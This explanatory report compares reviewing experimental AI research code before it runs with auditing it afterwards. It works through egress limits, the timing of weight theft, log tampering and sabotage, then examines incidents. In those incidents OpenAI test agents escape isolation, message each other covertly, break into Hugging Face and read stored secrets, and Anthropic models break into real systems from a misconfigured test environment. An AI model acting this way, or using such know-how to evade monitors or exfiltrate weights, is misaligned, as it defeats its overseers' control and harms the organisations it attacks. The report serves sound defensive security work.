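# Reviewing experimental AI research code before or after it runs

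## What are the two rules, and why is research code a hard case?

AI laboratories train and study their models on clusters, large groups of machines that run jobs for many people at once. A job is a program and its settings. Anyone who can submit one can make the machines read files, open network connections and use computing time, so a laboratory has to decide who checks a job's code and when. The asset laboratories worry about most is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

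Pre-execution approval requires a second authorised person to review and approve the exact version of the code before it runs. Post-hoc review lets code run unreviewed in a limited environment, but requires a second person to audit it before a deadline. A limited environment consists of machines on which code runs with few privileges, restricted network access and no direct access to the most sensitive assets. Of the two rules, only pre-execution approval can stop a harmful job from starting. Post-hoc review restricts what the job can reach and depends on somebody finding the harm in time to limit the damage.

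The choice is hardest for experimental research code, which people write to test an idea, change often and frequently throw away. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called research infrastructure a unique security challenge because its workloads are so varied and change so quickly. Laboratories have published little about how they review such code, so the comparison relies on studies of ordinary software teams, research on deterrence, known incidents and worked arithmetic.

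### One day under each rule

The arithmetic needs a laboratory, and the one below is invented. Its figures are illustrative, and no real laboratory reported them.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 |
| Code versions per researcher per day | 8 |
| Time to review one version | 10 minutes |
| Wait for approval, reading included | 2 hours |
| Audit deadline, counted from the start of the run | 72 hours |

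Together the researchers produce 4,000 versions a day. One researcher is adjusting a training script, the program that sets how a model learns from its data. Suppose each version takes her half an hour to write and half an hour to run. If she starts at nine and nobody reviews the code, she has her eighth result at five.

Under pre-execution approval, she finishes the first version at 9:30, a reviewer approves it by 11:30 and the result arrives at noon. She needs that result to decide what to change next, so she can't start the second version until then, and its result arrives at three. At five the third version is still waiting for a reviewer, and she has two results instead of eight.

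That is the bad case. If the eight versions do not depend on one another (for example, eight settings of the same parameter), she can write them back to back, submit the last at one o'clock and have every result by half past three, provided the cluster has room. Real work falls between these two cases. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, found that experienced engineers know their own balance between running unrelated ideas in parallel and running ideas that build on each other. However, in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the same study, one engineer recalled that running five ideas at once took up time and weakened focus.

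With post-hoc review, she works without interruption and has eight results by five. But it is possible that nobody else has read any of the code by then, and the auditor has until 9:30 on Thursday to review Monday's first version. By that deadline she will have run about two dozen more versions, some of them built on the first. If the first version copied something it should not have, it will have finished copying by ten on Monday morning.

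### How pre-execution approval works

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* is the fullest public description of such a gate, and covers the company's practice as of May 2024. Borg schedules jobs on Google's clusters.

The author first records the change in version control, a system that keeps snapshots of code, so that the request for review refers to one fixed version. A second person then reads the change and approves it or sends it back; most of Google's source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author. Next, an isolated build system turns the approved source into a runnable program and signs a certificate. The certificate lists the sources, the build settings and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the program. Finally, when the job reaches the cluster, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy for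 the identity it would run under. A job that fails the check does not start, even if the person submitting it is allowed to run jobs.

The signature is there because a reviewer approves text but a cluster runs a packaged program, which may not match that text. *Kube Policies BinauthZ Closing the Supply Chain Gap in Kubernetes*, from the payments company Block, gives the example of a label that pointed to the reviewed package yesterday but points to a different one today. A cluster that checks only the label will run the different package.

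Google applies the requirement to review "that exact version" to settings as well as code, so by default nobody can change a command-line value without review. This is bearable for a product, but a research experiment often consists of changing one setting, and under the strict reading each new value means another two-hour wait. A laboratory could exempt numerical settings, but it would then have to ensure that no exempt field can contain a file path, a network address or code. It would also have to stop approved jobs from downloading more code while they run, since no reviewer has seen that code.

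Even Google's gate allows a limited form of post-hoc review in rare emergencies. A developer can set a flag and run unreviewed code, but must give a reason. The system logs a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

### How post-hoc review works

When post-hoc review is the standing rule for research, the cluster saves a copy of the code, its settings and the libraries it uses before the job starts. It keeps the copy where the author can't change or delete it. The cluster should save this copy whether or not the author submits the code to the shared repository. Google keeps readable source for at least 18 months even when the author never submits it.

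The job then runs in the limited environment. OpenAI partly described one in 2024. It said that its research network blocks outgoing connections unless the destination is on an approved list, and that some higher-risk tasks run inside an extra layer of isolation. A laboratory can also cap how fast data can leave the environment, called an egress limit, to slow any leak through a permitted channel.

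While the job runs, the machines log which files it opens, which connections it tries and which further jobs it launches. Those logs must be kept out of the author's reach. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) met a small version of this problem in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, when they let AI agents rewrite training code to improve its score. An agent that controlled the measuring code could have printed a better score or a false running time, so they took every measurement outside the files the agents could edit.

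After that the code enters an audit queue. According to its *Audit User Guide*, the code-review tool Phabricator tracks each change under labels such as "Not Audited", "Approved" and "Concern Raised". The audit deadline is the time by which someone must review code that has already run. The review backlog is all the unreviewed code that has run or is waiting to run. If the auditors at the invented laboratory used all their 72 hours, the backlog would be about 12,000 versions.

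The last element is a consequence. When a deadline passes, the cluster might refuse the author's next jobs or block promotion (moving code or results out of the limited environment into shared code, larger training runs or systems that hold weights). A bad finding should stop any job that builds on the code and open an investigation. Without such penalties, the audit has little force. The *User Guide* for Phorge, another code-review tool, notes that authors have a much weaker incentive to deal promptly with problems from an audit than with problems from a review, because only the review blocks their work.

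The rule depends on the copy, the logs and the consequence. Without the copy, the auditor on Thursday reads a script that has been edited two dozen times, and a malicious author has had three days to delete the incriminating lines. Even an honest author may not be able to identify the version that ran. *Probing the Design Space* (2025), on tools for exploratory programming, describes how hard developers find it to match a result to the code that produced it. Without the logs, the auditor can see what the code was able to do but not what it did, and the script for a job that fetched its instructions from elsewhere looks harmless. If nothing happens when a deadline passes, busy people will let it pass, and the rule will then permit anything to run.

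Both rules depend on the detection rate, the share of reviewed harmful changes that the reviewer recognises as harmful. If a reviewer misses the harm in a review before the run, they approve the change, and the review delays the run by two hours without preventing the harm. Post-hoc review also depends on detection delay, the time from the start of a harmful run until someone recognises it as harmful, and response time, the time from that recognition until someone has stopped the code and contained its effects.

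### How research code differs from product code

*A call to arms* (2023), a paper on scientific software, says that researchers write the overwhelming majority of their code for a single use and then discard it. *Best Practices for Scientific Computing* (2012) points out that scientists often cannot know what a program should do next until the current version has produced results. Waiting for review therefore delays them more than it delays product engineers, who can usually pick up another task while a change is in review.

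Those papers describe science in general. Ning and colleagues report figures from machine learning, though their trials came from AI agents at a university working on small public training tasks. The agents submitted 1,197 trials in the main runs and kept 45 as improvements. Another 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed, overran a budget or broke some other limit. A person approving each trial before it ran would have read about 27 versions for every one kept. Reviewers of product code spend most of their effort on code that will stay, while a reviewer of experiments would spend nearly all of it on code that is soon discarded.

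The jobs also vary enormously in size. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports on a single language-model project on a cluster of 800 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Most of the jobs were small, but a few large ones took most of the processor time. Reviewing only the large jobs would protect a laboratory's computing budget, but it could miss a job that copies a file of weights, since such a job can be very small.

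The problem is awkward because much AI research needs direct access to model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI laboratories, lists training, inference (running a model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as work that needs this access. It places such work in weight enclaves, isolated parts of a network where systems have direct access to protected model weights. A limited environment by definition has no such access, so post-hoc review as defined here cannot cover these experiments. Either someone approves the code before it runs, or the researcher finds a version of the experiment that doesn't need the weights.

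Research habits also make both rules harder to apply. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) notes that research groups use code review, testing and version control inconsistently, "if at all". Large AI laboratories may have better habits, because they have more professional engineers than a typical university department.

Google lists "iterative development of machine learning code" among the few cases poorly suited to human review before deployment, and says it has alternative controls for them. Because Google built its review gate for very large systems and recommends the approach to others, this exception is evidence that the gate fits research poorly. It does not show that running the code first is safe, since Google does not describe the alternative controls.

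### Who might submit harmful code

The most ordinary culprit is a careless author. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* mentions a developer who accidentally deploys a test program to live systems, and someone in a hurry who skips the checks. It also mentions a malicious employee who slips cryptocurrency-mining software into a build. Such an employee is an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access.

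Someone with a stolen account can do the same damage as an employee, so Google counts stolen credentials as insider risk. The two look the same on the cluster. The prospect of an audit that ends in dismissal may deter an employee, but it is unlikely to deter someone using that employee's password from another country.

A state-backed insider has the support of a larger operation. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and with budgets of up to $1 billion. Such an insider can take months to write a change that looks routine, and might also recruit the reviewer. Neither rule gives much protection against two colluding employees if its only safeguard is the second person.

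AI agents also write and launch experiments. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself to an outside system, as "a distinct form of insider threat". The agents' speed alone is a problem for reviewers. In the study by Ning and colleagues, ten agents ran about 18 trials an hour, or about 435 a day. At ten minutes per trial, a person would need about 73 hours to read one day of their output. A laboratory must also decide whether the researcher who started the agents counts as the second person, since she asked for the code but did not write it.

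After its agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused, in its research clusters, frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. As OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then restored a more limited path for running code, and it now requires stronger isolation for any workload that executes model-written or other untrusted code.

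### Committing code and running it

Software teams have long faced a similar choice about when to review changes to their shared repository, the common store from which everyone builds. Recording a change there is called committing it. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary* defines both policies for its open-source projects. Review-Then-Commit requires consensus approval before any change goes in. Commit-Then-Review lets developers make changes at will, but a colleague may veto a change afterwards, which forces its reversal. The glossary describes the second policy as useful for rapid prototyping but says it may let more bugs through. Some projects use both. *The Different Development Modes*, a page on an Apache wiki, describes a team that commits first for most of the cycle and switches to reviewing first as a release approaches. Phorge's developers prefer review before publication,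 with audits as a supplement for less important changes, but they call their own advice "super biased" because they make code review software.

Researchers have compared the two orders in real projects, and their findings are relevant to the drawbacks of each rule. But code entering a repository is different from code running on a cluster. A team that finds a bad commit can reverse it and restore the repository, although anyone who has already used the code may still have a problem. Reversing the commit does not retrieve a file that a job has already sent outside the organization.

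Much experimental code runs without anyone ever committing it. *Planetary computing for data-driven environmental policy-making* (2023) describes data scientists who regard most versions of their code as "not worthy of committing". A laboratory that reviews every commit but lets uncommitted code run on its cluster therefore leaves most of its experiments unreviewed. Evidence from software teams applies fairly well to research code on how carefully people read a change and how long authors wait for a review, but poorly on how useful it is to find a problem late, because a late reviewer of a commit can usually still revert the change.

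## Which harms can a later review still undo?

An audit can prevent a harm only if somebody acts on the finding while the harm is still reversible. Post-hoc review therefore works only when

time until the harm becomes irreversible > detection delay + response time,

with the clock starting when the harmful job starts. The auditor must also recognise the code as harmful. If they miss it, the detection delay lasts until someone else finds the problem, which may be never.

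At the invented laboratory, detecting a problem can take up to 72 hours, because an auditor may read the code at the last permitted moment. Suppose it takes another 12 hours to reach someone with authority to act and then to stop the job, cancel its credentials and look for copies. The laboratory can then rely on an audit only for harms that take more than 84 hours to become irreversible. A theft that takes 80 hours would succeed even if the auditor spotted it after 72.

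Pre-execution approval meets the timing condition because the reviewer reads the code before the job starts. But if the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful job, nobody is scheduled to read that code again, and the harm may stay hidden for much longer than 72 hours.

Some harms cannot be undone at all, such as a competitor learning a method. Others could be undone, but only with more effort or expense than the laboratory would accept. The condition covers both, but for the second kind the laboratory has to decide how much effort or expense is too much.

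### Burglars and bomb material

The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed this way of thinking about computer networks in the 1990s, and *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) gives formulas for it. He called a network secure if its protection lasts longer than the defender takes to detect an attack and react to it. One of his examples is a jewellery shop with an ordinary window. The glass hardly delays the robbers, while the alarm and the police take 121 seconds, so the robbers have about two minutes to work in. Stronger glass helps only if it holds for longer than that.

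Schwartau thought defenders could measure detection and reaction but not protection, and he advised them to make the first two faster. A laboratory can follow that advice by setting a shorter audit deadline or rehearsing its response.

Nuclear inspectors use a similar condition. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material under agreements that set the goal of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". According to *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012), this wording had guided inspections for 40 years by then. What counts as timely depends on the material. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each form into metal parts for a bomb: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium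 in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

A laboratory could set each job's audit deadline by what the job can reach, with a short deadline for jobs near valuable assets and a longer one for jobs that can touch very little. It should also assume that a thief has a receiving server ready and has rehearsed the transfer.

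The nuclear case also shows why a deadline for detection should leave time to respond. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, pointed out that the agency aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium metal within one month, although it estimated the conversion time at 7 to 10 days. He argued that even detection within the conversion time would come too late for diplomatic pressure, because the agency's staff would not even have time to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. He also noted that actual inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted. A laboratory would repeat the mistake if it set its audit deadline equal to the time a theft takes, and falling behind on audits would delay detection further.

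### How slowly would stolen weights have to leave?

Model weights are unusual because a laboratory can calculate their protection time, at least for theft over a network, by dividing the file size by the rate at which data can leave.

Copying a 1-terabyte model out at 100 megabytes per second takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. To keep the copy incomplete for 84 hours (302,400 seconds), the limit on outbound transfers has to stay below about 3.3 megabytes per second.

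A limited environment should hold no protected weights, so this calculation matters mainly when that separation has failed, for example because someone set a file permission wrongly. It also applies to models that the job has trained inside the environment.

Several things make 3.3 megabytes per second too generous in practice:

- The cap must apply to everything leaving the environment, added together. If each machine has its own allowance of 3.3 megabytes per second, a job on 30 machines sends the model in about 2.8 hours again.
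- A thief can shrink the file. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces 1 terabyte to 250 gigabytes, usually at some cost in quality, and the cap would then have to be about 0.8 megabytes per second.
- The calculation assumes that the auditor notices. A thief who goes unnoticed at 3.3 megabytes per second has a full copy after three and a half days and could take about a hundred copies in a year.

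Monitoring can help. If an alarm reported unusual traffic within ten minutes and someone cut the connection within the next hour, a cap of about 238 megabytes per second would be enough. But such an alarm won't catch a thief who keeps traffic at its usual level.

A thief may also divide the theft among many jobs. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. At the cap of 3.3 megabytes per second, a half-hour job can send only about 6 gigabytes. A researcher running eight such jobs a day would need 21 working days to send the full terabyte, and auditors would read most of her jobs before she finished. They would have many chances to notice the copying, but if every job hides it in the same way, an auditor who misses it once may well miss it every time.

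Dividing the work is also a problem for approval before execution, because a reviewer who approves versions one at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar gap in AI chips, whose current security features do not stop an attacker from extracting data by combining individually authorised operations.

A laboratory could instead set the cap so low that theft fails even if nobody notices it. Ryan Greenblatt argues for this approach in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are much larger than most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code. A tight limit on the total data leaving the servers that run a model might therefore stop even an attacker in full control of them from removing the weights, while still letting the servers answer customers. If a model loses most of its value in two years because better ones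 replace it, a cap of about 16 kilobytes per second would make the theft pointless.

This method works only if legitimate outgoing traffic is not much larger than the model. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an attacker hiding 128 bytes in each user session. Stealing a 0.64-terabyte model this way would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, but only five and a half months at a billion. Someone replied that the method relies on a core assumption that a laboratory's normal outflow is comparable in size to the weights of its most capable model, and thought this reasonably likely.

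A low cap on data leaving the network may suit research jobs better than customer traffic, since a researcher often needs only a graph and a few numbers, which she can read on a screen inside the network. But the cap would hinder moving training data or saved models between sites. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical bandwidth limit at the edge of each weight enclave, and would send anything too large for it on encrypted physical media. They concede that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

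### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits as part of the security measures the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The limits apply to the environments where the model's weights are stored.

Anthropic caps outbound traffic mainly because model weights are so large that a cap makes them harder to steal. Unusual bandwidth use can also reveal an attempted theft, and security systems can then block the traffic. To set up the cap, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

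The company called these controls "preliminary" and, unlike most of its other measures, "experimental". It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make removing the weights before detection very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. The report gives no figure for the cap, so an outsider can't test the timing condition with Anthropic's numbers.

Anthropic also placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of these measures. The category covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which presumably includes many of the researchers whose experiments need weights. In a shorter announcement published at the same time, Anthropic promised to keep improving both its egress controls and its defences against such insiders.

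Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and described egress limits as a step towards this. In its May 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October 2026 it had built prototype isolated environments, mostly to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose, but these lacked the physical security that a real air gap would need. It planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future".

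### Small secrets leave at any speed

An egress limit does almost nothing to protect a small secret. The table uses the rates from the calculation above and illustrative file sizes.

| What leaves | At 100 MB per second | At 3.3 MB per second | At 16 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 3.5 days | 2 years |
| Source code, 10 megabytes | 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds | 10 minutes |
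| A page describing a training method, 5 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 1.5 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| A password, 20 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | About a millisecond |

An audit can't undo the harms in the last two rows, however short its deadline. An audit may still limit what a thief does with a stolen password, because the laboratory can change the password, but the laboratory can't change a stolen training method without giving up the advantage it provides.

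An AI laboratory's methods can be worth as much as its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines how to protect the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance. A rival who obtained a laboratory's unpublished methods could therefore save years of work.

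The study identifies 44 routes by which insights can leak, many of which involve no code. Insights are held in documents, messages, source code and people's memories, and they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The experts consulted for the study rated human intelligence operations and other non-technical routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability, from amateurs to leading states. Reviewing code, whether before or after it runs, would not stop a researcher from describing a method to a friend at a conference.

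Brass-Gershovich and colleagues centre their defence on compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that few people or systems have access to all of the information. In a limited environment, a job would be able to read its own project's code and data but not those of other teams. A malicious author could still leak her own project's methods, which she already knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest protection to reduce productivity more for methods than for weights, because protecting methods restricts conversations, travel and daily work, while protecting weights restricts access to one file.

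For leaks of methods, the choice between reviewing before and after the run depends heavily on what the job can read and where it can send data. If a job can read only what its author already knows, reviewing it first adds little protection against her, although it may still stop someone using her stolen account. If it can read all of the laboratory's code and send data to even one outside address, only a reviewer who spots the leak before the run can stop it.

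### The other harms compared

The next table applies the timing condition to six kinds of harm. It assumes the 84-hour total from above and the same limited environment under both rules. The entries on compute, corruption, spread and logs are inferences from how such systems work, because there is little direct published evidence on them.

| Harm | When it becomes irreversible | What the limited environment must prevent | Risk left under pre-execution approval | Risk left under post-hoc review |
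|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | When a usable copy is outside, after hours or days depending on the cap | Access to protected weights; total outflow above the cap | The reviewer misses the copying code | The auditor misses it, or the copy is complete before the response |
| Leakage of research methods | In under a second | Access to other projects' methods; contact with unapproved destinations | The reviewer misses the leak | Any leak through an open channel is permanent, even if the auditor finds it |
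| Corrupted training runs or results | Gradually, as other work comes to depend on them | Changes to shared data or saved models; promotion before an audit | A subtle fault passes review and colleagues trust the result more | Colleagues act on a false result before the audit |
| Wasted compute | Continuously, as each hour passes | Use of processors beyond a fixed quota | The reviewer approves a wasteful job | The job uses its full quota before anyone reads it |
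| Spread to other systems | Within minutes, if the laboratory can't trace where the code went | Access to other machines, lasting credentials and the power to start jobs elsewhere | The reviewer misses the means of spreading | The code has up to 84 hours to spread |
| Altered logs | Immediately, if no other copy exists | Any change to logs or to the saved copy of the code | The reviewer misses the tampering, and investigators later lack evidence | The auditor reads a false record and may miss every other harm |

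Wasted compute can't be recovered, but it is the easiest of these harms to tolerate because a laboratory can limit the loss in advance. A job limited to 8 processors can waste at most 672 processor-hours in 84 hours, or about $1,300 at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour. A job that could take over a cluster of 800 processors might waste 67,200 processor-hours in the same time, or about $134,000, and would hold up everyone else's work. With a quota, the laboratory can leave small jobs to the audit and require approval only for large allocations.

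Spread is more dangerous because it makes the response take longer. If code copied itself to one new machine every ten minutes, and each copy did the same, there would be 4,096 copies after two hours, given enough machines. The 12 hours allowed for the response might be plenty for one infected machine but far too short for four thousand. Engineers can in principle wipe and rebuild every machine, but they have to know which ones the code reached and which passwords it read there. The environment should therefore start each job on a clean machine, give it credentials that expire when it ends, and block it from starting work anywhere else. It also helps if one command can stop a job and everything it has launched.

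A job that alters its logs defeats the audit. The IAEA lists falsified records among the ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material, and notes that concealment may begin before the state removes any. A malicious job could likewise change its logs before copying files. The machines should therefore send each log entry immediately to a separate system that the job can add to but can't edit. If the entries stop, the system should raise an alarm or stop the job, because a missing record can be as useful to an attacker as a false one. Anthropic's roadmap includes a plan to build central records of all its critical AI development activity by January 2027 and to have AI search them for signs of misuse by people or models. Such a search could considerably shorten the time it takes to detect misuse, if it worked well and the records were accurate.

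### Why sabotage gets more expensive to undo

A later review seems to work best against sabotage, because nothing has left the laboratory. If a job corrupts a result, the laboratory can delete the result and run the experiment again.

Suppose an experiment on Monday uses 50 processor-hours to compare two mixtures of training data, and someone has tampered with the measuring code so that the worse mixture appears to win. If the auditor finds this on Thursday, before anyone has used the result, repairing the damage takes another 50 processor-hours. But if a team has already used the result to choose the mixture for a 30-day training run on 1,000 processors, and the tampering is discovered halfway through, the laboratory has lost 15 days and 360,000 processor-hours, 7,200 times what the original experiment used.

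The harm can keep growing after that run ends. Researchers may use the finished model to write training data for the next one, or compare later models against its scores. Undoing the sabotage then requires a record of everything that relied on the bad result, and clean copies from before it. If the laboratory deletes old saved models after a few months, a fault that stays hidden for longer may be impossible to repair.

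Sabotage that makes a good idea look bad is harder to trace, because the researcher drops the idea and there is no later work built on it to examine. An auditor who finds the tampering within a few days can still tell the researcher to try again, but after a year the people who understood the idea may have moved to other projects.

Decisions based on an experiment's results can be even harder to reverse. If managers release a model because of a false result in a safety test, withdrawing it later won't undo what users have already done with it. If they published the weights, they can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

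A laboratory can keep sabotage easy to undo by not letting anyone use an experiment's result until an auditor has read the code. The experiment can still run immediately. People who want to use the result have to wait for approval, but auditors only need to review the few experiments that succeed, because researchers discard the rest. The rule doesn't stop researchers from telling colleagues about unaudited results. Managers could reduce that risk by refusing to start expensive runs based on them.

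### Could a strong enough environment replace review?

If the environment prevents so much harm, a laboratory might reasonably ask why anyone should read the code. A harmful job could do little damage on clean machines with fixed quotas, no path to the weights and a very low cap on outbound data. These limits also apply to every job at any hour, while a human reviewer gets tired and can be deceived. Engineers can test a bandwidth limit directly because it is simple. Greenblatt's version of this argument is strong because it assumes that the attacker already controls the servers.

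This is a good argument for relying less on reviewers to prevent the theft of weights. For other harms, it has two problems. One is that nobody knows about all of an environment's flaws. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment gave several models access to the internet, and they broke into real computer systems. Someone reading the code or the logs may notice an attempt to exploit a flaw that the engineers missed.

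The other difficulty would remain even in a perfect environment. Researchers run experiments to learn from the results, so some output has to leave the environment. The environment can limit an output's size and destination, but a false result can be as small as one digit, and these limits don't show whether a measurement was reported honestly or a trained model contains a hidden fault.

A little algebra shows when it matters whether the review comes first. Let *q* be the chance that the environment fails to contain a harmful job, *d* the detection rate, and *t* the chance that a discovery comes early enough to prevent the harm. Assume for simplicity that reviewers are equally good before and after a run, although an auditor also has the logs. The chance that the harm succeeds is

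- *q*(1 − *d*) under pre-execution approval
- *q*(1 − *dt*) under post-hoc review

and approval in advance lowers it by *qd*(1 − *t*).

Suppose *q* is 10% and *d* is 50%, both invented values. For a leaked method, *t* is zero, so the harm succeeds 5% of the time with approval first and 10% of the time with an audit afterwards. For weights behind a working cap, *t* might be 90%, which gives 5% and 5.5%. A better environment reduces both the risk and the difference between the two rules. If *q* falls to 1%, approval in advance can lower the risk by at most half a percentage point.

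With corrupted results, *q* is close to 100% because the experiment is meant to let results out. The harm succeeds about 50% of the time under pre-execution approval. Under post-hoc review, it succeeds about 55% of the time if a block on promotion raises *t* to 90%, and about 85% if people use results freely and *t* is only 30%.

All these figures apply to code that runs in the same environment under either rule. A laboratory that trusts its reviewers might give approved code more access, which would raise *q* and could cancel the benefit of reading the code first.

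## How long have harmful actions gone unnoticed?

At the invented laboratory, somebody reads all the code within 72 hours after it starts running. In most of the known cases, the organisation took weeks or months to recognise the harm. None of these organisations has publicly described an audit deadline like the one in post-hoc review, so the delays show how long discovery takes when nobody has to check by a fixed date.

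| Case | Harm began | Who recognised it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Google's AI files | May 2022 | Google, December 2023 | About 19 months |
| Interference with ByteDance's training jobs | About June 2024, according to press reports | ByteDance, by August 2024 | About two months, unconfirmed |
| Change to Grok's instructions | 14 May 2025 | Users, the same day | Hours |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | Anthropic, 24 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |
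| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August 2026 | At most 54 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | At most 5 days; 9 days |

### An engineer, an intern and a chatbot

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking files about the chips and software Google uses to train its AI models. According to the indictment, he began uploading the files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google found the uploads in its network records in December 2023. Closing his account could not make the information secret again. Neither kind of code review would have caught him, because he could copy documents without running an experiment. An audit of the network records might have caught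 him much earlier.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, alleged in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research project's training jobs. It said it had dismissed him that August, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Press reports described about two months of sabotage, but ByteDance called the reported damage exaggerated and gave no start date in its statement. Review before or after the run might have helped if the intern changed code that a colleague would normally read, but ByteDance did not say whether he did.

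xAI had a review rule, and somebody got around it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of its Grok chatbot, which then brought up a political claim about South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were public and strange. xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process, and it promised checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. It could restore the old instructions quickly, but people had already read the answers. An approval rule that the machines enforced, like Google's gate for its clusters, would probably have prevented this.

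### Insider case collections

Larger collections of insider cases show longer delays, but most of them cover fraud. In *Insider Threat Study*, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) examined 80 fraud cases from the US financial sector for Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme, using US Secret Service case files. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds. On average, the frauds went undetected for almost 32 months, and audits were the most common way of detecting them. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed investigators about 1,921 cases from around the world and found that the median fraud lasted 12 months. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds.

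An audit deadline of 72 hours would require detection about 300 times faster than the CERT average. But fraudsters usually take small sums repeatedly, and these studies measure time to detection from the first one, which nobody was required to examine within three days. The figures are a better guide to how long a patient insider can go undetected in an ordinary organisation than to how an auditor would perform when given a particular program to read by a deadline.

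### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It assumed the agents were isolated from one another and from the internet, apart from a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

This boundary had failed weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents were leaving each other messages on the shared service by 12 May and reaching the internet through it by 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run could continue.

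The service broke down under the agents' traffic on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, the tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuild.

People at OpenAI had therefore noticed parts of the problem at least three times before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although the staff who responded on 27 June had found one. An audit can fail in the same way if the auditor notices something odd but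 doesn't recognise the danger, or tells nobody who can stop the job.

An audit that took the full 72 hours, followed by a 12-hour response, would have been too late to prevent the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data but would have stopped the agents about four hours before they took control of any servers. The agents returned to the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, so an auditor would have found the problem just after midnight on 11 July and the response would have ended around noon. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m. that day and first ran their own commands on its servers at 4:07 p.m.

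The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after that return to the internet, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The companies connected the two investigations on 20 July, when credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

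Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and before then agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from an OpenAI store. OpenAI did not shut down the last known version of that model family until 29 July. Both companies could replace credentials and rebuild machines, but the agents had also put some of Hugging Face's private data in public repositories, where anyone might have copied it.

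Requiring approval before the job ran would probably not have prevented the attack. The agents wrote the harmful commands only after the job had started, so a reviewer would have seen a known test and its settings. A careful reviewer might still have questioned the test's impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

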